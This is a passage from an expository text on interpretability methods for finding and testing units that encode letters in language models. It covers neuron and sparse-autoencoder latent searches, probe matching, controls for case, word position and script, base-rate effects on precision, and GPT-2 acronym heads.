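The first term is the correlation with the best-matching neuron. The second is a baseline, the correlation with the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The baseline is needed because the best of many thousands of matches will look fairly good by luck, and the mixtures go through the same search. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

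The eight letters not included in the count of 18 may still have neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled cutoff, so a neuron for one of those letters could fall just below 0.5. The model could also represent a letter with several neurons that each respond to other things. Since the five models share their architecture, training text and tokeniser, we can't tell from this result whether a different family of models would have the same neurons.

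Gurnee and colleagues treat alphabet neurons as a subclass of unigram neurons, which respond to one particular token and are mostly in the first two layers. They split the activations of some unigram neurons by the token's place in the word. For example, the token "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "Gigantism". Neurons that looked like duplicates sometimes responded differently to these cases. Two neurons for the same letter could differ in the same way, so near-duplicates need to be tested individually.

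Neurons are worth searching even where a good autoencoder exists. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the behaviour, so neurons described it about as compactly as autoencoder latents did. When they measured the values that a layer's neurons jointly write to the residual stream, instead of individual neuron activations, they needed about 100 times as many units. They tested grammar, not spelling, so the number may differ for letters.

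### Matching latents to a probe

Chanin and colleagues searched for autoencoder latents differently. They took Gemma 2 2B's residual vectors at the word being spelled in their first-letter prompts and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the other 20% for testing. They then measured the cosine similarity between each probe's direction and the encoder row of every latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder, and chose the latent with the highest similarity as the candidate for that letter. The encoder row is the right part of the latent to compare because it determines when the latent fires.

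They report that each probe had one or at most a couple of clear outliers among thousands of latents. Their plot for the layer 0 autoencoder that contains 7112 and 7657 has one or two obvious latents for most letters, although its caption describes the similarities as those of decoder directions. A clear outlier is reassuring because the choice of candidate then doesn't depend on small differences in the ranking.

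This method is limited because cosine similarity depends only on direction, while whether a latent fires also depends on its bias and, in Gemma Scope, its threshold. A latent could point almost exactly along the probe but have such a high threshold that it fires on only a few L-tokens.

A k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ uses the latents' actual activations, so it takes the threshold into account. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on all the latents at once, with a penalty on weight size that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the latent with the largest positive weight. In layers 0 to 9, latents chosen this way had nearly the same average F1 scores as latents chosen by cosine similarity. They chose cosine similarity because it needs less computation.

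The agreement suggests that the choice of method doesn't matter much here, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. Both methods learn from the same labelled tokens, so both could select the same prefix latent.

Both can also miss half of a feature that is split between two latents, as the L feature is between latents 7112 and 7657. Allowing a second latent raised the probe's F1 for L by about 0.08 in that autoencoder but made almost no difference for N. Trying $k = 2$ is therefore a quick way to check for a second latent.

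### Choosing the tokens to compare

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced the k-sparse method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and applied it to neurons in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 properties. The ones closest to spelling are what they call plain text features, such as whitespace and capitalization.

Their method first ranks the neurons, then trains a new probe on the top $k$. One simple ranking uses the difference between a neuron's average activation on tokens with the property and on tokens without it. This favours neurons with large activations, so a neuron with small activations that separates the two groups perfectly can rank below one with large activations that separates them badly. With $k = 1$, a researcher can avoid this problem by fitting a separate probe to each neuron in the layer.

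They also found that early layers often represent local patterns, such as particular sequences of tokens, through combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. If a layer represents a letter this way, no single neuron will score well. A search limited to one neuron ($k = 1$) would then fail where a search with $k = 5$ or 10 might succeed.

The choice of negative examples can matter as much as the ranking. For example, if a probe for politicians uses random tokens as negative examples, it may find a neuron for people in general, because few random tokens refer to people. If the dataset contains only names of people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political.

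If a researcher compares tokens that start with a capital L with random tokens, most of which are lowercase, a neuron that responds to any capital initial will score quite well. Comparing them only with other capitalized tokens rules out that neuron, but can't distinguish a neuron for "starts with capital L" from one for "starts with L". The comparison set needs capitalized tokens that start with other letters, tokens that start with a lowercase l, tokens with L as their second letter, and tokens that start a word with another letter. An even mixture of these is better than a random sample of text, in which some of them would be rare.

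### Capital letters and the token "_P"

Bricken and colleagues found some relevant units, though they weren't searching for letters. Their smallest autoencoder, with 512 latents, has one latent for words in title case and another for text in full capitals. A careless search for a capital letter could return latents like these.

They also found latents that each fired on a single token, apparently every time it occurred. One fired on "_P" at the start of a word the tokeniser had split, such as "_P" + "attern". This puzzled them because the model could get the same effect without using its neurons, by learning which tokens tend to follow "_P".

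Their explanation is that the model has many features for "_P" rather than one, each for a different context and with different effects on the next token, and that a small autoencoder has too few latents to separate them. When they manually inspected larger autoencoders, they found that many P latents for different contexts had replaced the single one. So a clean letter latent in a small autoencoder may be an average over several more specific features. The P latent is also evidence only about the token "_P", since a latent that fires on every "_P" doesn't necessarily fire on "_Paris" or "_p".

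In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many latents still fired on single tokens, such as "span" and "file". A latent for one single-letter token could therefore reflect only which token is in the text. A latent that fires on many tokens with the same first letter is harder to explain this way, because those tokens have unrelated vocabulary IDs.

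All of these searches use the token on which a unit fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) instead finds letter latents by the output tokens they promote or suppress, which identifies units related to the first letter of the next token.

### Lucky matches and held-out tokens

Searching for the unit that best matches a label always returns one, even if no unit matches it well. Comparing 16,000 latents with 26 letters means 416,000 comparisons, and some matches will look strong by chance.

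Suppose the test list has 260 tokens, ten for each letter, and every latent fires on three of them at random. The chance that all three start with the same letter is

$$\frac{9}{259} \times \frac{8}{258} \approx 0.001$$

That probability is small for any one latent, but among 16,000 it gives about 17 latents that fire on only one letter. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. On a dashboard limited to these tokens, all 17 would look like letter units. Searching every layer, or several autoencoders, produces more.

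Researchers can avoid this by choosing the unit on one set of tokens and testing it on another. If the 17 latents again each fired on three random tokens from a new list of 260, the chance that any of them would fire only on its original letter would be less than one in a thousand. The researcher has to make every choice on the first set, including the layer, the autoencoder and any firing threshold. If someone tries 20 autoencoders on the test tokens and reports the best, those tokens are no longer held out. Related words should also stay in the same set, as they did in Kaushal and Mahowald's tests.

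It also helps to rerun the whole search with the letter labels shuffled among the training tokens. The best score from that run shows how well a unit can do by chance when that many are searched. A real candidate should score clearly higher.

Checking a latent on held-out tokens guards against picking one that scored well by chance, but its label can still be wrong. If most of the U-tokens in both the selection and held-out sets start with "un-", a latent for that prefix will score well as a U latent.

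## Testing what the unit fires on: letter, capital or word start

A latent can score well as an L unit on held-out tokens and still track something else those tokens share. On most word lists, a token that starts with L also starts a word and follows a space. To tell which property the latent tracks, a researcher needs tokens that have some of these properties but not others.

### A grid of letter, case and position

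The simplest design crosses three properties: whether the token starts with the letter, whether its first character is a capital, and whether the token begins a word or continues one. This gives eight cells. The researcher fills each cell with, say, 100 different tokens in ordinary sentences and records the share of tokens on which the unit fires.

The firing rates below are invented. They describe a latent that fires on a lowercase l at the start of a token, whether or not the token starts a word.

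| First letter of the token | Token opens a word | Token continues a word |
|---|---|---|
| l | 94% | 91% |
| L | 3% | 2% |
| another lowercase letter | 1% | 1% |
| another capital | 0% | 1% |

Changing the letter's case lowers the latent's firing rate from 94% to 3%, and changing the letter lowers it to 1%. Moving the token into the middle of a word lowers it only to 91%. With 100 tokens in each cell, the standard error of this 3-point gap is about 4 points, so the gap is no reason to think the latent prefers word starts. An 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point preference at the 5% significance level would require about 1,200 tokens per cell.

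Other explanations predict different patterns. A unit for "starts with L" in either case would fire throughout the top two rows, and a unit for capital initials would fire in the second and fourth rows. A unit for words that begin with a lowercase l would have a high rate only in the top left cell. Testing only the left column would give 94%, 3%, 1% and 0%, which fits the lowercase-word explanation as well as the true one.

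A capital L inside a word is the hardest cell to fill. Ordinary prose has few examples, so most will come from text in full capitals, names like "McLean" and code like "userList". These sources also change the kind of text, and a unit for code would fire on "userList" whatever the letter. The matching cell for other capitals should therefore use the same sources, with examples like "userName". The researcher also has to check that the tokeniser splits each word just before the capital.

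The rows for other letters should include some tokens with an L after the first letter, such as "_slip". A unit that fires on these is tracking whether the token contains an L.

It also helps to record the latent's value before the threshold is applied, as well as whether the latent fired. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 outputs zero whether that value is 1.9 or −5. If capital L-tokens mostly produce a value of 1.9, the latent's direction responds to both capital and lowercase L-tokens, even though the latent fires only on the lowercase ones.

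### The leading space and the neighbouring tokens

The two columns of the grid differ in spacing as well as position. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, a token that starts a word in running text usually includes the space before it, and a token that continues a word never does. A unit that detects the space would therefore look like one that detects word starts.

Words that follow a bracket, a quotation mark or a line break often have no leading space, so they show whether a unit tracks the space or the start of a word. There are three groups to compare: "_lamp" after a space, "lamp" at the start of a line, and a token starting with l inside a longer word. A unit that tracks the space fires only on the first group, one that tracks word starts fires on the first two, and one that tracks token starts fires on all three. A token with a leading space can't continue a word, so there is no fourth group.

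The cleanest version of the test compares one token in two places. In GPT-2, for example, a paragraph that starts with "Farther" and one that starts with the word "art" both contain the same "art" token. Its embedding is identical in both cases, so any difference in firing must come from the surrounding text or the token's position in it.

In the closest published comparison, Gurnee and colleagues split GPT-2 neuron activations by where a string appears in a word. They suggest that the model uses such neurons to store token-level information that doesn't fit in the embeddings. But GPT-2 often has four tokens for a common word, capitalized or not and with or without a leading space. A neuron that fires on the whole word but not on the same letters inside another word could therefore be responding to the space.

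A unit can also respond to the token before the one on which it fires. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that was active when the previous token contained a comma. They reran their tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. A candidate that fires on "ictionary" may therefore be tracking the "d" before it. Shifting the letter labels by one token is an easy way to check.

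Position in the text needs a control too. Some GPT-2 neurons in layers 0 to 2 respond to how far a token is from the start of the text, whatever the token is. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes similar latents in Gemma 2 2B, including some that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. The paper measured how well each latent's direction ranked tokens by their distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. It used 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and kept latents with a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value. The sentence and paragraph latents were mostly before layer 10.

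Latents that fire at the start of a sentence could be mistaken for capital-letter units, because English sentences start with a capital. A test of capitals should include names in the middle of sentences and lowercase words at the start, even though a lowercase start looks odd.

### The role of the token

The letter A is an article in "A dog barked", an initial in "Philip A. Green", an answer label in "The answer is A" and a variable in "Let A be a matrix". If another sentence comes before "A dog barked", all four examples can use the same token, "_A". A unit that tracks the token or its spelling should fire on all four, while a unit for the article should fire only on the first.

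To tell whether a unit tracks a letter or its role, the researcher can test other letters in the same roles. B, C and D also serve as initials, labels and variables, though not as articles. A unit that tracks answer labels would fire on "_A", "_B" and "_C" after "The answer is", but not on "_A" in "Philip A. Green". The test also needs endings such as "The answer is yes", since a unit might fire on whatever follows those three words.

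Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so test sentences need to put the evidence for an initial before the letter. In "A. Green", the full stop that marks the initial comes after the letter, so the model can't use it when processing "_A". In "Philip A. Green", the first name comes before the letter and suggests that an initial may follow. A unit for initials could fire on the second example and miss the first without being unreliable.

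No published experiment seems to hold a single-letter token fixed while varying its role, such as using A as a label in one sentence and as an initial in another. The nearest evidence comes from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where larger autoencoders replaced a single latent for "_P" with several for different contexts. A wide autoencoder might therefore have separate latents for the two uses of A.

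### What the grid says about latents 7112 and 7657

The published examples for the two L latents in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B cover only part of the grid. For latent 7112, the "la" in "naplaćuje" and the "li" in "Søli" belong in the cell for a lowercase l that continues a word. Neither token starts a word or has a leading space, so these examples suggest that the latent tracks the token's first letter rather than either of those features.

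These two samples don't show whether the latent also fires at the start of words, but the first-letter scores suggest it does. Chanin and colleagues attribute a two-latent probe's better score on L to latents 7112 and 7657, and each test token appeared in the prompt as a complete word. If they are right, 7112 must also fire on many l-tokens that start a word.

The samples for latent 7657, "LC", "LIFT" and "Louise", all start with a capital L, so they don't show whether the latent would fire on the capital L in "userList". They are also all names or acronyms, so it would help to test an ordinary word capitalized at the start of a sentence, such as "Lamps". Chanin and colleagues describe 7657 as an uppercase L latent, which is the natural reading, but they didn't test whether it depends on the letter's position in the word or on the word's role.

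Their standard prompt, "dog has the first letter:", couldn't have provided one, because each test token takes the place of "dog". Even "ictionary", which normally continues a word, would stand there as a whole word, so the first letter of the token is always the first letter of the word. Precision, recall and F1 on this prompt therefore apply only to the left column of the grid, however many tokens the researcher uses.

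Words that span several tokens can separate a word's first letter from a token's first letter. When "Farther" starts a paragraph, the word begins with F, but its second token, "art", begins with A. A unit for token-initial A should fire at "art". If an F unit fires there instead, the model may be carrying the word's first letter forward to later tokens. A grid of firings on L-tokens alone would not show this.

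### When one letter has two latents

Latents 7112 and 7657 are an example of feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower latents in a larger or sparser autoencoder. Splitting by case does little harm to interpretation, because both latents are easy to find and simple to label. But it affects scores, because anyone who tests 7657 alone against the label "starts with L" will count every token that starts with a lowercase "l" as a miss.

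Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training k-sparse probes on 1 to 15 latents and looking for any added latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03. The letter L passed this test because its second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each latent after that added less than 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. With this test, they found more splits per letter in sparser autoencoders.

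The threshold does set a limit on how small a split the test can find. Suppose one latent fires on a share $s$ of the L-tokens, a second fires on the rest, and neither makes a false firing. The first latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of $s$, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

With both latents, the F1 is 1. The increase exceeds 0.03 only if $s$ is below about 0.94. A separate latent for capitals would therefore go undetected if fewer than about 6% of the L-tokens on the list had a capital. In the same idealised case, an increase of 0.08 would mean that the second latent covers about 15% of the L-tokens.

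An increase in F1 also doesn't show how the two latents divide the tokens. One latent could cover tokens with a leading space and the other those without, or one could cover tokens with a common prefix. Chanin and colleagues read the L latents' strongest examples and concluded that the latents differ by case. Running both latents through the grid would test that conclusion on tokens that neither dashboard shows.

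Other latents in the same model fire regardless of case. For example, latent 1085 in layer 3 fires on variants of one word, including "short" and "SHORT". Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders therefore separate uppercase from lowercase for at least one letter and combine them for at least one word, so a researcher can't assume either pattern.

### Precision and recall across the Gemma Scope autoencoders

For every Gemma Scope residual-stream autoencoder with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues computed the F1 score of the latent that best matched each letter probe. The average F1 varied widely between autoencoders but was always lower than the probe's.

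When the autoencoders were sparsest (low L0), the letter latents rarely fired on tokens without the letter but missed many tokens that had it. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision fell. Reporting only precision or only recall would therefore make some autoencoders look much better than they are. Chanin and colleagues note that even the more rigorous earlier studies of latents had mostly measured precision alone.

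Part of the gap between latents and probes is expected, because a logistic regression probe is trained on the letter labels and can use every entry of the residual vector, while the autoencoder is trained without labels. Choosing a better cutoff for each latent would improve only precision. It can't recover tokens where the latent is zero, which account for many of the misses, because a narrower latent supplies the letter's direction on those tokens instead.

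Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings, because the best L0 varies by letter. Many letters had their highest F1 at an L0 of around 30 to 50, but rare ones such as z had theirs at the lowest L0 available. Chanin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but letter frequency may account for some of it.

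### How base rates change precision

Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the tokens that start with L and on 2% of the tokens that don't. These two rates describe the latent's behaviour on each group separately. Its precision also depends on how many L-tokens the test contains. If $r$ is the recall, $q$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of tokens that start with L, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

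On a balanced test with 5,000 tokens that start with L and 5,000 that don't, the latent fires correctly 4,500 times and wrongly 100 times, so its precision is about 0.98. If only 4% of the 10,000 tokens start with L, a latent firing at the same rates fires correctly on 360 of the 400 L-tokens and wrongly on 192 of the other 9,600. Its precision falls to 0.65.

| Share of tokens that start with L | Recall | Precision | F1 |
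|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

On a list with equal numbers of every initial, each letter has a share of about 4%, or one in 26. Balanced tests like this are still useful for training probes and comparing latents, but a precision of 0.98 on one doesn't mean that 98% of the latent's firings in ordinary text will be correct.

The same arithmetic can change which of two latents scores better. Suppose latent A has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while latent B has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. B has the higher F1 for a letter that begins 10% of tokens (0.90 against 0.75), but A has the higher F1 for a letter that begins 0.5% of tokens (0.67 against 0.46). If low L0 produces latents like A and high L0 produces latents like B, rare letters should score best at low L0, as z did.

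It is therefore better to publish recall and the false-positive rate alongside precision. The grid also gives a false-positive rate for each kind of token, so readers can weight the rates by how common each kind is in the text they care about. For example, a latent that fires wrongly on 20% of capital initials and almost never on anything else will work well in a novel but poorly in a list of company names.

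### Evidence on capitals and names

Researchers have found units that respond to capitals, but few experiments separate the capital from what usually accompanies it, most obviously a name. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identifies a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, number 7507, that fires selectively on proper nouns. Nearly all proper nouns in English text start with a capital, so a unit that responds to capital initials, with some exceptions, could fire on the same words. Testing the latent on lowercase names and on ordinary nouns in headline title case would distinguish the two explanations.

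The same paper also reports a more general test of how well parts of speech predict whether each frequently active latent fires. The test used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English with a grammatical tag on each word. Single categories such as "verb" predicted poorly. The best predictor was a broad group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers.

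AUC is a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, so the AUC is the average of the share of firings that are on words in the group and the share of non-firings that are on words outside it. An AUC of 0.8 could mean 80% for both, which is a clear association but too weak to justify the label "fires on content words" for any one latent. It does make a word's role a serious alternative to spelling as an explanation in early layers, where one might expect only spelling to matter. Gurnee and colleagues also found GPT-2 neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms, and these weren't concentrated in any part of the network.

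Changing only the case of the text is a more direct test. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* does this in nine language models by writing the target passage in capitals or alternating case and leaving the rest in lowercase. The models consistently put more attention on the changed passage. This suggests that case affects later processing, but it doesn't identify the units responsible. Case also changes how words split into tokens, and a passage with more tokens has more places to receive attention, so the comparison needs to account for the number of tokens.

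A search for units that are active when a model writes in capitals may find units that track something else. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) lists the most active latents in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B for an uppercase task, with and without the instruction. According to the paper, boosting those latents would not lead the model to write in capitals, and they may reflect the formal or rigid kinds of text in which capitals are common. Ranking latents by activation in one condition tends to produce this result, because latents that are active on almost any text also rank near the top.

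### Evidence on word starts and joined pieces

Most of the published evidence on word starts is about information in the model as a whole. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda tested whether GPT-2 Small keeps track of which word a token belongs to. He and Gurnee wrote prompts with a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random lowercase words of one to three tokens each. They took the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the word's position among the seven. The words in the validation prompts didn't appear in the training prompts.

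The probe worked, especially for the first few words. It could often tell the second word from the third even when both ended at the same token position, so it must have used some information about where the earlier words began and ended, not just a count of tokens. Nanda didn't record the overall accuracy, and he describes the experiment as a few hours of rough work.

Nanda also points out that the probe could have used the leading space. It read the last token of each word, and if that token has a leading space, the word is only one token long. At a fixed position in the text, shorter words mean that more words have come before, so the space is a clue to the word's number. The positions also weren't balanced across the seven classes. He guesses that some attention heads collect the "begins with a space" signal from recent tokens, and that the model estimates the word count from the total.

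One of the follow-ups he proposes, feeding the model random sequences of tokens that don't form real words, would also suit a word-start unit. Some of the tokens would have a leading space and some would not. If the unit fires on every token with a space, it is tracking the space, but if it fires only when the tokens form a real word, it is tracking something closer to the word itself.

Gurnee and colleagues report a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that helps determine whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one. It raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. Such a neuron could be highly active at the end of words, so someone looking only at an activation grid might think it responds to word endings.

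None of these experiments varies the first letter and the token's position in the word independently. The best evidence that a letter unit fires regardless of word position is still the pair of samples on 7112's dashboard, and there seems to be no controlled test of this for any letter latent or alphabet neuron.

### Changing the script

A word can also keep its sound and meaning while all its letters change. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) automatically converted sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to the Latin alphabet, then compared the neurons and latents associated with each version in four Llama and Gemma models.

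They counted a unit as associated with a language if it was active much more often in that language than in others. To compare two sets of units, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in either (the Jaccard similarity). Two sets of 100 units that share 46 have a similarity of 0.30. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between the original and romanised versions was typically below 0.3, and the romanised versions shared almost no units with English. For Hindi, even removing the accents from the romanised text produced a largely different set of units.

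The overlap was low in later layers too, not only in the first layers, where different tokens would make it unsurprising. Among neurons it peaked at only about 0.3, around layer 9, and among latents it stayed low throughout. Shuffling the word order made less difference. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between the normal and shuffled versions was often above 0.7. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units depend mainly on the written form.

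Serbian seems to give the opposite result. People write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, whose letters correspond almost one to one. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the latents active on the same sentences in both alphabets, using Gemma models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The two versions share no tokens, yet they activated many of the same latents. Changing the alphabet altered the set of active latents less than rewording the sentence did.

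The two studies look at different units, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Verma and colleagues kept only units that are selective for particular languages. They would exclude a latent that fires for the idea of payment in every language, but Karne's overlap would include it. Serbian speakers also use both alphabets in everyday text, whereas automatically romanised Hindi may be rare in training data. Even in Serbian, the overlap is far from complete. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39 across languages, scripts and rewordings, compared with 0.13 for random sets.

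That second study also tested automatic labels. Latents whose labels described a meaning failed to fire on that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in English, and failed more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A label written from mostly English examples can therefore be too broad. The label "starts with the letter L" may also be too broad if the latent responds only to the Latin letter.

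Neither line of work tests single letters, so neither shows whether an L latent would fire on the Cyrillic л. Chanin and colleagues' token list doesn't help either, because it contains only the letters of the English alphabet. One of the words on 7112's dashboard, "naplaćuje", is also a Serbian word, written "наплаћује" in Cyrillic. A researcher could collect words like this, keep those whose Cyrillic spelling has a token beginning with л, and check whether 7112 still fires.

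## Units for the letter just read and units for the letter to come

The tests so far compare a unit's firing with the token on which it fires. A unit that pushes the model to write an L next would do badly on these tests. In "the lamp fell", it would fire on "_the", because that is where the model predicts "_lamp". Its dashboard would highlight unrelated words, and a researcher who looked only at those words would probably discard it.

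### Comparing the current and the next token

To detect such a unit, a researcher can label each position with both the first letter of the current token and the first letter of the next. The firing rates below are invented.

| Where the unit fires | Current token starts with L | Next token starts with L | Unit for the letter just read | Unit for the letter to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "_little" in "little lamp" | yes | yes | 93% | 71% |
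| "_lamp" in "lamp fell" | yes | no | 92% | 6% |
| "_the" in "the lamp" | no | yes | 2% | 68% |
| "_the" in "the dog" | no | no | 1% | 5% |

Only the two middle rows separate the explanations. Text in which neighbouring tokens often share an initial, such as an alphabetical list, mostly fills the first and last rows, so it helps very little. Split words can also be ambiguous. The one-layer model's latent for "_P", described earlier, fires just before pieces like "attern", so it could be responding to the P or helping to predict the continuation.

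The next token in the text isn't always the one the model predicted. After "She switched off the", a model might predict "_lights" or "_lamp" even if the text continues with "_radio". A unit that promotes L-tokens could reasonably fire there, but this would appear as an error in the table. A better test is to add up the probability the model gives to all L-tokens at each position and compare the unit's activation with that total.

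### Reading a latent through its output tokens

The second test uses the latent's weights and needs no text. Latent $i$ contributes $f_i d_i$, its strength times its decoder direction, to the residual stream. Let $u_v$ be the unembedding vector for token $v$. If no later layer intervenes, the latent changes that token's logit by about

$$f_i\,(u_v \cdot d_i)$$

The strength is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on $u_v \cdot d_i$. Suppose this product is 0.3 for "_red" and 0.1 for "_blue". At a strength of 10, the latent adds 3 points to "_red" and 1 point to "_blue", which multiplies the odds of "_red" over "_blue" by about 7. Sorting the vocabulary by this product shows which tokens the latent promotes most and which it suppresses most.

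García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same calculation to attention heads and call it logit attribution. The calculation is approximate because the model rescales the residual vector just before the unembedding. They treat this rescaling as linear, which is usually reasonable but can hide a latent's main effect. For example, latent 14325 in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B belongs to a group whose top tokens are mostly uninterpretable, but removing its direction strongly changes how spread out the model's predictions are. Much of this effect disappears when the rescaling is held fixed.

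The list is harder to interpret in early layers because many later layers can still change the result. There is a further problem with letter latents in GPT-2, which uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Suppose an early latent represents that the current token starts with L, and its decoder direction points towards the embeddings of L-tokens. Projecting that direction onto the vocabulary will put L-tokens at the top, even if the latent has nothing to do with the next token. In such a model, a list of L-tokens from an early layer doesn't show which token the latent tracks, so the firing comparison is also necessary.

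### Alphabet latents in Gemma 2 2B

The researchers behind *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used this projection to search Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. For each latent, they took the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. They called it an alphabet latent if at least 90% of the tokens in either set started with the same character, ignoring any leading space. In layer 25, the model's last, 114 latents passed. Four of their examples are:

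| Latent | Initial | Share of text tokens on which it is active | Share of its 100 tokens with the initial | Some of those 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 16% | 98% | _RI, _rb, getR, _r, R |
| 4664 | C | 14% | 93% | _getC, _CC, setC, _c, Cs |
| 357 | B, then R | 0.6% | 91% | _BR, _Br, Bra, br |
| 14857 | C, then U | 0.6% | 91% | _Cur, cur, CUR, _Kur |

Unlike the pair of L latents in layer 0, these latents affect capital and lowercase tokens alike, with or without a leading space. Of the exceptions, "getR" and "setC" have the letter at the start of a second word in computer code, and "_Kur" differs from "_Cur" only in its first letter. So "the next token starts with C" is a good label for latent 4664, but slightly too narrow.

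Most letters probably have several such latents. Some affect many short tokens that share only their first letter, while others affect longer tokens that share at least their first two. The researchers attribute this to feature splitting, possibly driven by how often particular letter sequences occur. Their rule doesn't distinguish between the two types, because 100 variants of "current", "currency" and "cursor" would also share a first letter. A simple extra check is to count how many of the 100 tokens share their first two letters.

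Twenty-one of the 114 latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, the paper's threshold for a dense latent. They make up about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. An R latent this active must often fire when the next token doesn't start with R. If 3% of the tokens in a text start with R and a latent is active on 16% of tokens, at most 19% of its firings can come right before an R-token. It might fire weakly wherever an R-token is one of several plausible continuations. It might also lower the scores of R-tokens, since the rule counts suppression as well as promotion and the published examples don't separate the two.

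The researchers ablated the latents that affect the spread of predictions and steered some that follow the topic of a passage, but they didn't ablate or steer any alphabet latent. They also report no comparison between an alphabet latent's firing and the next token's first letter. The claim that these latents relate to the next token is therefore based on the weights. In layer 25 the weights are fairly good evidence about the latents' effect on the output, because only the final rescaling and the unembedding come afterwards, but they don't show when the latents fire.

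One of the paper's experiments bears on whether dense latents are artefacts. The researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 25, removed the directions used by all its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but the experiment tested them as a group and didn't test letter latents separately.

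### Why alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer

The researchers found dense alphabet latents only in layer 25. This fits the way the role of dense latents changes across the model. In early layers they mostly track a token's position or grammatical type, in middle layers they track the content of the passage, and in the final layers they mostly affect the output. Their number also rises in the last two layers.

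Latents for the first letter of the next token are probably dense because the model has to score every possible next token at every position. By the last layer, information about likely first letters is useful almost everywhere, so a latent that carries it can be active on a large share of tokens. A latent for the letter just read is much less likely to be dense, because only a small share of tokens start with any one letter.

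The search method may account for part of the pattern, because it finds only latents whose directions already line up with the unembedding vectors. It would miss a latent in layer 15 that led the model to write an R by activating neurons in later layers if the latent's own direction projected onto unrelated tokens.

### How GPT-2 copies letters into acronyms

To write an acronym, a model has to choose each letter using letters from earlier in the text. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with W, V and Z. They chose unfamiliar combinations so that the model couldn't rely on memorised acronyms.

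Every word in these prompts consists of two tokens, a capital letter with its leading space and the rest of the word, such as "_C" and "ane". Only 381 of the 6,775 common nouns in the starting list split this way. The acronym also had to consist of three single-letter tokens. The model's score is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong capital letters. GPT-2 scored 2.22 on average, which corresponds to the right letter being about nine times as likely as the most likely wrong one.

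They used activation patching to find the components responsible. In the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the correct next letter is L. They ran a second prompt with "Tandem" in place of "Lender", copied one component's output from that run into the original run, and measured how much the score for L fell. A large fall means the component carried information about the third word.

Replacing the outputs of the neuron layers made little difference. Four of the model's 144 attention heads stood out for all three letters of the acronym. They are heads 8.11 (layer 8, head 11), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. When the model is about to write a letter, these heads attend to the capital at the start of the corresponding word. García-Carrasco and colleagues named them letter mover heads.

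Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it outputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed the embedding of each capital-letter token through the second set and projected the result onto the vocabulary. When they added the four heads together, tokens with a leading space showed a clear copying pattern, in which "_C" raises the logit for "C", "_D" raises the logit for "D", and so on. Head 8.11 alone showed only a faint pattern.

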